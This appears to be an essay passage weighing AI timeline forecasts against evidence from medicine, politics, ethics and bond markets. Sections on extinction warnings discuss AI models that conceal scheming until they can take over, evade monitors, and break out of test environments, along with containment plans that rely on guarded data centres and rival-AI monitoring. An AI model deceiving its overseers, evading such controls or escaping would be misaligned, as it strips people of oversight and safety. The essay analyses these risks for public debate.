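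If Altman is right, Y no longer needs forecasting, and his promise depends entirely on Z. Economic data so far provide little basis for estimating Z. Todd noted that, as of October 2026, AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment. Altman promised abundance for the 2030s, and most forecasters expected no such effects by now, so his prediction hasn't failed. But the lack of large effects does mean there is much less evidence for the second premise than for the first.

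In November 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a shorter-range prediction that AI would make significant strides in biology and health within 12 to 18 months, so by about May 2028. That is soon enough to check, but only if people agree on what counts as a significant stride.

### Whether anyone can know Z

Amodei lists five limits on what any amount of intelligence can achieve. The outside world moves at its own speed; cells take days to grow, and patients take years to get better or worse. The necessary data may not exist. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. People have laws, habits and institutions that an AI should respect. The fifth limit is the laws of physics.

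Very few of these limits affect mathematics. A proof doesn't require growing cells, recruiting patients or getting a regulator's approval, and other mathematicians or a computer can check it. Because the theorems AI proves show what it can do without most of these obstacles, they are good evidence about X but poor evidence about Z.

Suppose a new treatment currently takes five years of laboratory research and seven years of trials, and a disease needs three attempts at a treatment, each building on the results of the last.

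| Case | Research | Trials | One attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | 36 years |
| Research 10 times faster | 0.5 years | 7 years | 7.5 years | 22.5 years |
| Research 100 times faster | 0.05 years | 7 years | 7.05 years | 21.2 years |
| Research 10 times faster, one-year trials | 0.5 years | 1 year | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |

Increasing the speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold saves little more than a year over three attempts, while shortening the trials saves 18 years. Whether the disease ends within Amodei's decade therefore depends almost entirely on the trials, and a forecaster couldn't predict it from knowledge of AI alone.

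Amodei argues that most clinical trials are slow because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small effect. The average cancer drug adds only a few months of life. Approval is much quicker when a treatment or vaccine works very well, as with the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which took nine months. He thinks powerful AI would produce treatments good enough to shorten the whole process to about a year.

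This argument works well for treatments whose effects show up quickly. COVID was so common that many people in the vaccine trials caught it within months, so researchers soon saw who the vaccine had protected. But a trial of even a perfect drug for preventing Alzheimer's would have to wait for people in the comparison group to develop the disease, unless scientists found an early sign that reliably predicted it. Amodei accepts a version of this point for ageing, saying that AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without anyone knowing it by then.

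Missing data may be just as hard to overcome. Martin Borch Jensen, the founder of Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer that AI will hit a bottleneck on questions that need "data that we can't scale". To see how several organs interact in a disease, researchers still have to study living animals. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* also gives Moderna's cancer vaccine as an example of the delay. The vaccine's first trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, although enthusiasts have credited AI with it.

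Over longer periods, AI might get around some of these limits. Amodei suggests that it could develop laboratory models accurate enough to replace some animal and human experiments, or help reform the trial system. Developing better models depends at least partly on intelligence, but reform and access to the treatments depend on legislators and regulators. Even Amodei guesses that only about half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

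The slowest unavoidable step, such as a long trial, sets a minimum for Z, which is enough to reject some promises. There is no similar way to calculate a maximum, because a government can delay a treatment indefinitely. Forecasters could help by giving a separate Z for each disease and stating the trial length they assumed.

### The charge that dates serve fundraising

Some critics think the content of these forecasts matters less than what companies gain from them. The AI Now Institute argues that by keeping AGI "always on the horizon", companies keep attracting investment in the chips and data centres they need. It also thinks talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse not to deal with the harm that existing AI does. It draws a parallel with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The US government spent a billion dollars on that programme, partly out of fear that Japan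 would dominate AI, but the programme failed to meet its own goals.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how such promises can last. Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints, but *deep hype* promises to transform civilisation at a point too distant for anyone to check the promise now. AGI is supposedly near enough to require investment and light regulation, but too distant for its promoters to be held accountable yet.

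He also claims that AGI dates often follow funding cycles. His examples include Altman's "few thousand days" to superintelligence (September 2024), Amodei's "as early as 2026" (October 2024), and the 2030 date for AGI given by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (June 2025). But these are different people forecasting different events. Testing the claim would require comparing the same person's forecasts before and after their company raised money.

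Three months after calling the cancer line a cliché, Amodei used a stronger version of it in a pitch to investors, which gives the charge some support. In 2024 he had written that spending too much time "talking your book" was bad for the soul. But he had been making much the same medical prediction for two years, so he didn't invent it for the share offering.

The part about regulation is harder to assess. Amodei uses his near date to argue that governments will have to act, although he wants only limited rules for now. The AI Now Institute replies that warnings of catastrophe also help the industry, because they make AI seem all-powerful. That may be true, but if promises and warnings both count as marketing, it is hard to imagine a statement about AGI that would count against the theory. The institute's 2025 claim that AGI talk hides the "shallowness" of current models has also held up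 poorly, now that AI solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

A forecaster who profits from a forecast makes it weaker evidence, but doesn't make it false. Suppose chief executives promise a cure within ten years 95% of the time when one is coming and 80% of the time when it isn't. Someone who gave the cure a 20% chance before hearing such a promise should still raise the estimate, but only to about 23%.

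The sensible response is to look for support from people with less to gain. Early values of Y have a good deal of it. Forecasters outside the companies, including the AI Futures Project, give dates not very different from Amodei's, and Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about recent progress. There is much less support for a Z of under ten years. Marcus reports that the chief executive of Eli Lilly was among those who pushed back on Amodei's promise, even though the drug company would presumably make a great deal of money if AI found cures that quickly.

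## How dates are used in warnings of extinction

People who warn of extinction often start from the same year Y as people who promise abundance. The optimist then estimates how long the benefits will take to follow, while the pessimist estimates how far safety research will have got by then:

1. Someone will build superhuman AI by about year Y.
2. Researchers will not know how to align it by then.
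3. Misaligned superhuman AI would end human control and probably kill everyone.
4. Therefore governments and companies must act before year Y.

Premise 3 doesn't involve a date. If misaligned superhuman AI would overpower humanity in 2028, it would presumably do so in 2060 too, unless people had built much better defences by then. Premise 2 depends on whether Y comes before the year in which researchers learn to align such a system. Someone who moved Y from 2028 to 2045 could stay just as worried if they expected alignment to take until 2070.

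The conclusion depends on timing because action takes time. Suppose the timeline of the invented forecaster whose median for AGI was 2030 also applies to superhuman AI. If governments begin negotiating a treaty at the start of 2026 and need three years, there is a 36% chance that the treaty comes too late. If they begin two years later, the chance is 53%. The case for starting early therefore requires a substantial probability that superhuman AI will arrive within the next few years, but doesn't require 2027 or any other single year to be right.

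The deadline in a warning may come before the year in which people die. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people probably lose their last chance to control the AIs about two and a half years before they die. Lifland told AXRP that the AIs in the story are in no rush and wait until they are extremely likely to survive on their own.

### A warning without a year

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, but they give no year. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI for many years, and Soares is its president.

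*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones. In a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, it says that nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after the cube goes into hot water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. The book considers the date of superintelligence hard to predict. Its easy prediction, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default.

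The book's website compares warning about AI without giving a date to the position of the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The same page, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, gives examples of poor forecasts about AI. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. Their forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Expert forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people have to act without knowing the date, because they may not learn it until it is too late.

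Advice to act *now* still depends on a rough timeline. If superintelligence were certain to arrive no earlier than 2300, the claim that it would kill everyone could still be true, but stopping AI research this decade would achieve very little. MIRI gives a rough timeline in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, where it says it would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. Those loose percentiles are enough to support Yudkowsky and Soares's advice without a precise arrival year.

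Their version has the advantage that its claim about what would happen still stands if 2027 and 2030 both pass without superintelligence. The disadvantage is that no passing year can ever be evidence against it. The comparison with ice also assumes a lot, because predictions about melting ice rest on repeated observation and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky disliked the title *AI 2027*. He later wrote that it sacrificed credibility when 2027 came for the sake of "pretending to be a prophet", and that it harmed more cooperative people for short-term gain. He hadn't complained at the time because he didn't expect complaining to have any effect. A co-author replied that the team had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected.

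Another participant in the exchange thought Yudkowsky had implied dates himself, because he had a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether the world would end by 2030 and had attacked forecasts of 2050 far more than very early ones. This seems a fair point, although an implied date is much harder for the public to remember than one in a title.

### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is easy to predict partly because developers will get only one attempt. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, also on the book's website, divides AI development into two periods. In the first, AI is not capable enough to kill everyone or to resist being aligned. In the second, one or more superintelligences could kill everyone if they preferred to. Researchers can test their methods safely only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

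The threshold matters so much in warnings of extinction because the first AI able to kill everyone has to be safe already. A company can usually fix a bad product after releasing it, but if that AI is misaligned, nobody may be left to fix it.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) uses two lost space probes to illustrate the problem. NASA's engineers knew they couldn't repair the Viking 1 lander on Mars by hand, so they designed it to receive software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so they couldn't correct the mistake. In 1993 NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that had built up in the pipes during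 eleven months in space, and no test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

An AI poses a difficulty that a fuel valve doesn't, because it may behave differently when it knows that it could succeed. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when a sensible thief would repay the ten dollars to get the billion.

His argument is compatible with AI taking time to win and with researchers learning from weaker systems. Similarly, France fought many battles in 1940 and had learned a great deal from the previous war, but it had only one chance to stop that invasion.

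A commenter on *Irretrievability* noted, though, that Germany's attack was also a single attempt, and it worked. Having one attempt doesn't make failure likely unless the task is also hard. Engineers with a 50% chance of success on each try have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries, but engineers who succeed 99% of the time hardly need the extra tries. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is nowhere near that reliable, mainly because people understand what goes on inside AI far less well than NASA understood space. Most of the disagreement is about that separate claim.

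### Whether warnings would come first

Many alignment researchers accept that there will be a first dangerous system but expect a lot of useful failures beforehand. Commenters on *Irretrievability* quote several of them. Paul Christiano expects ordinary trial and error to teach researchers much about alignment. Sam Marks suggests that AI may try to deceive people while it is still bad at deception, which would give them chances to respond.

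An alignment researcher develops this objection in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. The book's website describes a thought experiment in which readers test a colleague, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. The researcher replies that there will be many Bobs. Early ones will do an intern's work, later ones will manage teams, and others will run a town and then a province. For the catastrophe to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If people failed, it would be because they "had many shots and missed them all".

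One answer is that the last step differs from all the earlier ones, however small the steps are. A model that couldn't take over has little reason to try, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a model that could take over would behave. If developers catch ten models scheming and retrain each one, they may have removed the scheming, or only the kinds their monitors can detect. They couldn't tell which until a model had a real opportunity to take over.

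How much warning people get may depend on whether misaligned AIs act early or wait. A model that expects its developers to replace it soon with a successor that has different goals might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success. Most such attempts would fail, and people would learn from them. If the model expected its successors to share its goals, it could do better by waiting. So two people can agree on the date of the threshold and still disagree about whether there will be any warning before it.

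People might also fail to learn from the warnings they get. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, traced the probable causes, and redesigned the spacecraft. AI companies mostly respond to bad behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. A smaller disaster would probably involve a much weaker AI, so people could blame a terrorist, or the weakness of the model, and carry on developing AI.

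The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems supports part of each case. As the optimists predicted, it was a serious failure that happened in public and fell well short of catastrophe, but it didn't stop the race. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't simply keep learning from such incidents. He replied that he worries most about failures that a clever model would conceal until it no longer needed to.

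It is still unclear how much the lessons transfer. One participant in the *non-review* discussion noted that a machine that works in America usually works in Australia, so a new environment doesn't always bring new failures. But nobody yet has a good way to measure how different the environment after the threshold will be.

### Catastrophe without a threshold day

These warnings assume that there is a first dangerous system. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls that kind of danger *decisive* and contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms from AI interact and weaken society over time. A society might survive manipulation, insecure computer systems or economic disruption alone, but together they could weaken it so much that a later shock it would once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

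*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions have less reason to look after them. This could happen without a shock or an AI plotting against anyone. Kokotajlo has a similar worry about job losses, and expects governments to care less about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

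Here is an invented version with dates:

| Year | What happens | Cost of reversing it, as a share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | AI does a third of the work that people used to do for pay | 5% |
| 2038 | Most tax revenue comes from AI companies, and few voters have jobs | 20% |
| 2044 | AI runs most of the army and civil service and writes most of the news | 60% |
| 2050 | Voters elect a party that promises to restore human control, and it fails | Nobody can do it |
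| 2065 | AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy, and the population begins to fall | Nobody can do it |

A forecaster would have trouble choosing a single date for this story. The public discovers the problem in 2050 and the deaths begin around 2065, but the last chance to prevent them comes before either date, and its timing depends on how much people would sacrifice. If they would give up a fifth of their income to regain control, it comes in 2038. If they would give up no more than a twentieth, it comes in 2032, when hardly anyone would see an emergency. The point of no return depends as much on politics as on AI, and a better forecast of AI capability wouldn't reveal it.

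Most of the argument that relies on a date no longer applies either. The AI in the table needn't be superhuman, and every system could be doing exactly what its owner wants. Solving alignment by year Y, in the usual sense of making each AI follow its developers' intentions, might therefore not remove this danger. Forecasters could help more by tracking measures such as workers' share of income or the share of government revenue that comes from workers.

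The story's weak point is the long period in which people fail to react. Voters would have years to tax AI companies or share out their profits while doing so was still easy, and they could ask honest AI advisers what was coming. But a country that held back might fall behind one that didn't. And if superintelligence arrives in 2030, a decisive catastrophe could happen before most of the dates in the table.

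### What a later date changes

A delay could give researchers time to solve alignment, or they could spend ten more years worrying and still face the same event. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to show how a delay might help. In its scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Kokotajlo sets out four principles for the agreement. Governments would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions. AI companies would publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing. Other companies and countries would be allowed to catch up, so that nobody holds an overwhelming lead. If the deal collapsed, the data centres built since it began would be destroyed, for example through kill switches that the rival country controls.

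The last of these is included because a failed delay could be worse than none. Chips would keep accumulating during the agreement. Kokotajlo thinks that if it broke down, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and the intelligence explosion would be correspondingly faster.

The timing of a delay also matters. Suppose solving alignment takes three years of work by AIs as good as top human experts, and superintelligence normally follows such AIs within nine months. Pushing the whole sequence back by ten years would still leave at most nine months for the work. *AI 2040* instead has AI pause at the level of top experts in the mid-2030s, so that vast numbers of these systems can do alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs, thinking a hundred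 times as fast as people, could do so in a few years.

Those AIs would first have to be honest. Scott Alexander, who also wrote some of the new scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan doesn't assume they will be. It keeps the AIs in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies and countries monitor them. He accepts that none of this would contain a true superintelligence.

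The plan has another limit, which follows from the accumulative story. It delays superintelligence but not the economic changes that come before it. Under the plan, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and Americans live on a dividend from the AI economy. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that no longer needs its citizens' work might eventually stop paying them. The AI Futures Project relies on openness and competition between many AI suppliers to prevent this. These may be enough, but postponing superintelligence doesn't help.

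Forecasters who have estimated the value of delay think, in their judgement, that it is large. Greenblatt (2025) estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. His scenarios also differ in how seriously people take the danger, so time can't account for the whole gap. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on LessWrong, thought that three years with near-human AI before anything was obviously superintelligent would make takeover about a third as likely. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan goes ahead, and he and his co-authors gave something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening. Lawfare has since reported that he changed that estimate.

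A longer delay isn't always safer. Alexander's biggest worry about going slowly is that the agreement would collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Countries might also cheat, though the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips and that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the rest. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue in the meantime. If they carried a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year (an invented figure), ten years of delay would add about 2 percentage points of risk, which would be worth accepting for a large fall in AI risk. A hundred years would add about 18 points, more than the 15% AI risk that Kokotajlo thinks would remain.

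In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that the plan would only postpone extinction, because researchers would eventually find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict what researchers could share, since a requirement to publish their work would give everyone the method. The team replied that the plan already tries to slow such discoveries, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Neither side knows whether such a method exists. If it does, and someone could find it within ten years, the agreement would have to control ideas as well as chips, and controls on ideas are much harder to verify.

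Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues at MIRI propose a halt with no end year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would keep the halt in place until development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe. Despite the year in its title, *AI 2040* also allows its pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander would wait until 2100 for superintelligence if necessary, but only once AIs that people had good reason to trust were preventing wars and coups. Until such AIs are in place, he thinks the agreement has a decade or two to achieve something before it is likely to collapse.

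## Whether the outcome must be utopia or catastrophe

*AI 2027* has two endings, and many arguments about superintelligence allow for only two outcomes. The economist Jakub Growiec, for example, calls transformative AI a filter, after which civilisation will "either strongly accelerate its growth, or vanish". He expects this filter within one to four decades.

If this is right, no other date in history matters as much as the transition date. The two-outcome view behind it combines three premises:

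1. *Settlement:* the transition to advanced AI determines how the long-run future goes.
2. *Permanence:* nobody can undo the result afterwards.
3. *Clustering:* almost every possible result is close to either the best possible future or a ruined one.

If settlement fails, the transition is one important event among several. If permanence fails, people can repair a bad result. If clustering fails, the transition may still decide a great deal, but people could avoid a catastrophe and end up with a future much worse than they might have had.

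### Whether the transition settles the future for good

Extinction is permanent, but any other outcome lasts only if something keeps it in place. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) suggest two ways another outcome could become permanent. An AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and reload old versions to check that its goals haven't changed. Space settlement could also permanently fix who owns what. The distances between stars may make a star system much easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever arrives first could keep it. They think that a lock-in, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction.

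A sceptic could reply that even world wars and global dictatorships fade in importance over a long enough time. MacAskill and Assadi answer that earlier rulers didn't have these tools. That is a fair answer, but no institution has come close to lasting millions of years, so the claim that one could rests entirely on argument.

The examples of lock-in support the claim that outcomes could be permanent better than the claim that they would all be settled at once. People might lock in the goals of the first human-level AI, the form of a world government, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space. These decisions could come decades apart, and some could come before AGI. A dictator might at first be secure for only ten years, find a way in that time to rule for another twenty, and then get AGI in time to rule permanently. In that case, the dictator's rise to power would have mattered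 more than the date of AGI. If accumulative risks are the main danger, there may be no decisive event at all.

### Why Bostrom put existential risk first

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians, who add up everybody's wellbeing and count future people equally, should treat minimising existential risk as "priority number one, two, three and four". An existential risk threatens humanity's extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

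The argument depends on how large the future could be. If it could last a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of it, which is as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk of losing all of it. Almost any delay is therefore worthwhile if it makes the future safer. Bostrom later proposed a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

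Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike, so it is a good guide only if their differences are small compared with the gap between them and catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledged this limit, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad, and less useful when they vary continuously.

MacAskill and Assadi show what the rule can miss by splitting the value of an action in two. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. If an action changes these from *P₀* and *K₀* to *P₁* and *K₁*, its total value is:

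(*P₁* − *P₀*) × *K₀* + *P₁* × (*K₁* − *K₀*)

The part before the plus sign is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the part after it is the benefit of making the surviving future better. In one of their examples, governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. If *K₀* is 100, the extra safety is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the damage is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so forming the world government does more harm than good, even though it is the right choice under Maxipok.

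### Whether futures cluster at the extremes

Suppose a dictator who cares about little except order comes to power during the transition and has AI enforce a constitution for ever. Everyone is healthy, safe and well fed and lives for centuries, but nobody may criticise the government, change religion or leave. Most people would consider this society better than extinction but worse than the best that civilisation could have achieved. Small changes, such as allowing novels or banning newspapers, would make it slightly better or worse. MacAskill and Assadi use a simpler version of this case, in which society could be anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good depending on what the dictator wants. Anyone who believes that outcomes cluster at the extremes has to explain why everything in between is unlikely.

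To explain this, Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would converge towards the best course over time. One argument for this is that people's selfish wants are limited but their moral aims are not, so very rich people would eventually spend nearly all their extra wealth on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants are unlimited too. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Others might spend their surplus on a mistaken cause, such as building ever more temples to their god. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out.

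The claim that societies converge on utopia or catastrophe is also hard to reconcile with the claim that their early institutions will be permanent. A mediocre society can become excellent only if its members can keep correcting their mistakes, and a constitution that AI enforces forever could stop them. The stronger the case that lock-in will happen early, the more likely it is that lock-in will preserve whatever mixture of good and bad exists at the time.

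Another defence of clustering is that value has an upper limit. Many people feel that a hundred billion people living in peace and freedom, all wonderfully happy, would be most of what anyone could hope for, even though the universe has room for vastly more. If so, nearly any surviving civilisation might get close to the limit. But the limit would have to be low enough for most of them to approach it and high enough that the present world hasn't already done so. Suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad, so futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

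The best use of resources could also be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, which would make everything else nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly.

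Even if the best use is that much better, different groups may divide the resources. If people who want the best use control 30% of the galaxies, and everyone else produces a thousandth as much value per galaxy, the future will have about 30% of the maximum value. This seems to me the most damaging objection to clustering, because it assumes only that no single group controls all the resources and doesn't depend on any view about what is valuable.

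A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, defended Bostrom's rule in another way. The commenter thought that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would count as existential catastrophes, because they would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. The commenter accepted that a universe split evenly between good and bad uses would be an exception. This argument may save maxipok as a guide to many decisions, but it relies on a broad meaning of "catastrophe". The orderly dictatorship might count as one even though everybody in it is healthy and many are content, which isn't what most people imagine when they hear that AI will bring either utopia or catastrophe.

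### What experts say when they have more options

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence. The scale ran from "extremely good", where people's lives quickly become far better, through mildly good, neutral and mildly bad outcomes to "extremely bad", where humanity might die out. Although 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, the median was only 10% for extremely good and 5% for extremely bad. This suggests that the typical researcher thought one of the three middle outcomes more likely than not.

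An earlier survey that they cite, which a different team ran in 2019, shows the middle in more detail:

| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | Median probability, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| Good overall | 27% |
| Roughly neutral | 16% |
| Bad overall | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 2% |

(Medians for separate options need not add up to 100%.)

Researchers disagreed strongly in 2023 about the probability of an extremely bad outcome. The mean was 9%, nearly twice the median of 5%, because some gave far higher probabilities. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

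These answers are stronger evidence against the everyday version of the two-outcome view than against Bostrom's. A researcher who ticks "extremely good" may be thinking of a rich and healthy Earth, but a philosopher who compares that outcome with billions of settled galaxies might value it at close to zero.

LEAP's spring 2026 forecasts estimate how large AI's effects will be by 2040, whether good or bad. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will have effects as large as those of a "technology of the century" like electricity, a 24% chance that they will be as large as agriculture's, and an 11% chance that they will be as large as those of the rise of humans. The remaining 30% went to smaller effects. Skilled forecasters gave almost the same answers, with 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

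Electricity changed nearly every part of life without bringing utopia or extinction, and AI of similar importance presumably could too. Experts' forecasts of AI's importance are rising, though. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53% in nine months. A forecast for 2040 also doesn't cover the long run, so someone could expect AI to resemble electricity in 2040 and still think it will eventually lead to utopia or extinction.

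### Why both extremes have the same economic signature

If investors expected either extreme soon, financial markets might reflect it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that either expectation would raise real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean less to them then than it does now, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save. In both cases, lenders would want more interest before they gave up money today.

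A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

*r* = time preference + extinction hazard + γ × growth

Time preference is how much people favour the present just because it is sooner. The hazard is the yearly probability of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With γ = 1:

| Expectation | Time preference | Extinction hazard | Growth | Real interest rate |
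|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary economy | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| AI raises growth to 30% a year | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| AI brings a 10% yearly risk of extinction | 1% | 10% | 2% | 13% |
| AI raises growth to 12% a year | 1% | 0% | 12% | 13% |

The last two rows have the same interest rate, so someone who saw a rate of 13% could not tell whether investors expected a boom or feared extinction. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) consider the extreme cases, which they call "doom" and "bliss". After doom, nobody is left to spend savings, and after bliss, everyone already has everything savings could buy. A bond that pays out after either event is worthless to its owner, so the two have the same effect on prices.

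In a January 2023 forum post that later became a paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

### Objections and newer evidence

Low rates are weaker evidence than the formula suggests, partly for reasons that Chow and colleagues acknowledge. People who are unsure whether AI will make them rich or poor may save more in case it makes them poor. If γ = 1 and the uncertainty about growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this extra saving lowers the interest rate by about 2 percentage points. New products, or a desire to have more than the neighbours, could also keep extra money valuable no matter how rich people become. In those cases, bliss might no longer raise interest rates, while extinction risk still would.

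AI's effect on interest rates also depends on who receives the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI that automates most labour raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero. This can happen, for example, if the gains go to shareholders while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had found strong upward pressure on interest rates, because households would compete to build up wealth before AI arrived. The two predictions are opposite because they come from modelling different parts of the economy.

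The market evidence is just as hard to interpret. The natural real interest rate is the rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Estimates of it for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, which appears to match what Chow and colleagues predicted. But in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four such estimates over the three-day windows around AI model releases and found net declines of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. If AI were causing the rise, one would expect at least some of it to occur when AI news came out.

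In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi found the same pattern in bond yields when they studied 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led Metaculus forecasters to expect AGI sooner. If the basic theory is right, good news about AI progress made investors expect slower growth or think doom and bliss less likely.

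Taken literally, the second reading means that an average release reduced the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. If 30 such falls had lasted and added up, investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of nearly 3%, which seems high for people lending to the government for decades at low rates. Other explanations may be more plausible. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI-driven growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Rich shareholders might also save much of what they gain from AI and put some of it into safe bonds.

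In May 2026, Asia Business Daily reported that the market's real interest rate for the five years starting in 2031 was about 2%. With a time preference of 1%, growth and extinction risk account for only the remaining 1%. Under the simple formula, even a 10% chance of 30% growth in a given year would raise that year's rate from 3% to more than 5%. So the rate gave no sign that investors expected either extreme in the early 2030s, although Kokotajlo and many others think one could well arrive by then. But a low rate is also compatible with a moderate transition, or with a huge one whose gains go mostly to shareholders. The low rate is therefore some evidence against an early date, but it gives almost no evidence about how the transition will end.

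### Bostrom on when to launch

In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made the future safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now and reaches a very different answer. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

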